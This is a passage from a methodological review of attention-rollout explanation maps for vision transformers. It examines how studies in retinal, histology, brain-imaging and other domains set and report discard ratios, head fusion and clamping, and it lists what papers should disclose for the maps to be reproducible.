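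For hypertensive disease, the maps highlighted small arteries, points where arteries cross veins, and the edge of the optic disc. Two senior retinal specialists confirmed that the patterns in correctly classified cases were clinically plausible. Du and colleagues don't report how many maps the specialists reviewed or whether they knew the diagnosis. Every photograph of the retina shows the optic disc and large vessels, so a map that always highlighted them could look plausible for more than one disease. In a stricter review, the specialists would match each map to a disease without knowing the diagnosis.

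The maps also cover only the photograph, one of the network's three inputs. The others are cross-sectional scans and clinical data such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Without the clinical data, the AUC fell only to 0.929, so the images usually carried most of the information. For a single patient, though, the map can't show whether the prediction depended on the photograph or the blood pressure reading. As in the street-view model, most of the attention came from earlier training, because the first 18 of the 24 layers that process the photograph were not retrained.

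This verdict may differ from the street-view one mainly because retinal specialists know where each disease leaves signs, and a map that matches a known sign is easier to approve. Nobody knows which part of a street photograph should indicate depression.

Other reviews of medical maps were unfavourable. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* (2025), an expert pathologist examined maps for slides of lymph nodes with metastases. The rollout maps highlighted some tumour cells but tended to emphasise artefacts and empty background, and including the residual connections made this worse. Discarding also gives the residual path more weight, so a high ratio might have a similar effect. In the blood-cell and ultrasound comparison, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, gradient rollout produced scattered maps that often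 highlighted irrelevant background.

### Tissue slides and clamped scores

Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, used plain rollout and mention no discard step. Their network predicts from a slide of bowel cancer whether the tumour has microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that affects treatment. It encodes up to 12,000 tiles of the slide separately, then combines them in a two-layer transformer. The location of a highlight is more trustworthy here than in a standard 12-layer vision transformer, because each token starts with information from its own tile alone and rollout has fewer layers to trace.

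Two pathologists annotated 160 high-attention tiles from 40 patients. Wagner and colleagues had also run each tile through the transformer by itself to get a class score, which supplies the class information that rollout lacks. Among the annotated tiles, 99% of those with high class scores and 81% of those with low class scores came from the tumour. Mucinous tissue, a known sign of the instability, appeared in 40% of the high-scoring tiles and 10% of the low-scoring ones. The pathologists annotated no low-attention tiles, so it is unclear from these figures whether high-attention tiles came from the tumour more often than randomly chosen tiles would have.

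Wagner and colleagues scaled the finished scores to between 0 and 1 and clamped them at the 5% quantiles to make the maps easier to read. Clamping raises scores below the 5th percentile to the 5th percentile and lowers scores above the 95th percentile to the 95th percentile. Suppose one tile scores 1.0 and the 95th percentile is 0.2, so that 95% of the tiles share the bottom fifth of the colour scale. Clamping lets the colours spread over the range up to 0.2, which makes differences among most tiles visible.

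Clamping can create ties at the top and bottom, but unlike discarding entries before rollout, it never places a tile above one that originally scored higher. Clamping also tends to tone down bright spots, while discarding often strengthens them. Anyone with the finished scores can redraw the map without the clamp, but they can't recover the discarded routes from those scores.

### A study that filtered twice

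Deighton, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Functional ultrasound imaging combined with machine learning for whole-brain analysis*, filtered both the attention and the finished map. They trained networks to tell from images of blood volume in a mouse's brain whether the mouse had received the drug MK-801 or only saline. For the vision transformer, they used rollout with maximum fusion and a discard ratio of 0.9, but gave no reason for choosing that ratio. They then averaged the maps over the recording and kept the top 15% of pixels. They checked that their conclusions held with other percentages, but report no such check for the discard ratio.

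This study compared the selected regions with measured changes in blood volume. By 55 minutes after the injection, blood volume in the drugged mice had fallen by 8.9% in the regions from the vision transformer's map and by 3.4% elsewhere. For a gradient-based map from a convolutional network of about the same accuracy, the falls were 13.6% in the selected regions and 2.6% elsewhere. The vision transformer's map also included areas outside the brain, which Deighton and colleagues attribute to a "checkerboard" artefact of attention rollout.

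The measurement shows that the selected regions responded to the drug more than the rest of the image did, but it does not show that the network relied on them or explain why the vision transformer's regions were less specific. The network may have used different evidence, rollout may have located that evidence incorrectly, or maximum fusion with a discard ratio of 0.9 may have favoured the wrong patches. Redrawing the maps at a ratio of 0 would have helped distinguish the last explanation from the others.

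### Missing settings

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, studied images altered to fool a vision transformer. They found that plain rollout covered a larger area than gradient rollout, and concluded that plain rollout identified an image's features better. But the area covered also depends on the discard ratio and head fusion. They don't report a discard ratio for either method, so the difference may come from the settings.

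AlSaad, Albasha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of vision transformers and vision foundation models for sperm morphology analysis*, used gradient rollout on a network that sorts sperm cells into normal and abnormal, and inspected ten example images. The maps mostly highlighted the head and midpiece. The researchers recommend such maps for quality control and for generating hypotheses, but not as "proof of clinically valid reasoning".

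AlSaad and colleagues' other results support that caution, because they show a failure that can't be predicted from highlights on the right part of the cell. The best models had an AUC of 0.982 on test images from the same three datasets as the training images. When the largest dataset was left out of training and used for testing, no model exceeded 0.654.

| Study | Discard ratio | Head fusion | Layers | Reason for the ratio | Test beyond inspection |
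|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodorivsko and Spigler | 0.8 | maximum, minimum and mean | not stated | clearer pictures | none |
| Deighton and colleagues | 0.9 | maximum | all 16 | none given | change in blood volume |
| Du and colleagues | not stated | not stated | not stated | none given | none |
| Wu, Pan and colleagues | not stated | mean for gradient rollout | all | none given | none |
| AlSaad and colleagues | no discard step mentioned | mean | all | not applicable | none |
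| Wagner and colleagues | no discard step mentioned | not stated | both | not applicable | class scores for single tiles |

Only two of these six studies state a ratio. *DRStageNet*, the model for grading diabetic eye disease, used 0.1, so the reported ratios range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Some descriptions would mislead anyone trying to reproduce the maps. *PROTEGO* and *Enhancing Monkeypox Diagnosis with Transformers* (2025) both give a formula for plain rollout that multiplies the attention matrices without adding the identity matrix, so code written from it would leave out the residual connections. The monkeypox paper also presents plain rollout as a source of class-specific explanations, which it can't provide.

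### Choosing the ratio by eye

Deighton and colleagues chose their network's depth and number of heads by testing which combination was most accurate. Researchers can't choose a discard ratio this way, because changing it doesn't change the network's predictions. Without a separate test, they have little basis for the choice except how the map looks.

Choosing the discard ratio by how the map looks favours plausible maps, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a researcher draws each map at five ratios, and each version has a 30% chance of highlighting the expected object, regardless of what the network uses. If the five versions were independent, at least one would highlight the object in 83% of images (1 − 0.7⁵). Real maps at neighbouring ratios resemble each other, so the figure would be lower, but still above 30%. The researcher could then publish mostly sensible-looking maps that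 contain no information about the network.

Choosing the discard ratio by how the map looks is most harmful when the network is wrong for a reason worth discovering. In the ferry example, a researcher who regards the date stamp as noise would raise the ratio until only the hull remained, removing the one sign that the network had learned a shortcut. A specialist's later approval adds little, because the specialist judges the map by the same standard the researcher used to choose the ratio.

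The choice of layers creates the same risk. *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification* (2025) presents a heatmap for one skin image, made by averaging the attention in layers 3 to 5 of a 24-layer network. Attention in the early layers was spread over the lesion and its surroundings, while attention in deeper layers was concentrated on small, dark or irregular areas. Averaging different layers would therefore have suggested that the network looks for different features.

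Khodorivsko and Spigler published maps that didn't make sense to them, but other researchers may leave such maps out, which would make the published examples look better than the method's typical output. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the ratio on a separate set of images before drawing the maps for publication, and by printing the map at a ratio of 0 beside the filtered one. Ayyar and colleagues compared cutoffs using measured scores, which is even better if the scores include a test of faithfulness.

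### What a paper should report

Naming vit-explain and its version is not enough to reproduce a map, because users choose the ratio and head fusion themselves and copies of the code differ. A paper should give:

- the model weights, the layers in the rollout and the head fusion
- the discard ratio, whether the cutoff applies to a whole layer or to each row, and any entries exempt from it
- the weight of the residual path and the method of normalisation, with a check that every row sums to 1
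- for gradient rollout, the target class and the treatment of negative values
- any scaling, clamping or enlargement of the finished map
- the exact code, including local changes.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the ratio, how many settings they tried, and how they picked the example images. The examples should include images the network got wrong. If specialists reviewed the maps, the paper should report how many they reviewed and whether they knew the diagnosis and the network's answer.

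A map of one image per class can illustrate a method, but it can't support a general claim about how the network works. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* (2026) describes its maps well. It states that they show last-layer attention, averaged across heads, for one image per disease, and it warns readers not to treat them as outlines of the diseased area.

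A claim that the highlighted regions drove the prediction needs a test on the model, with a random order for comparison. Jia and colleagues provide both for their wafer maps. They also state the rollout formula, which averages the heads and gives the residual path equal weight.
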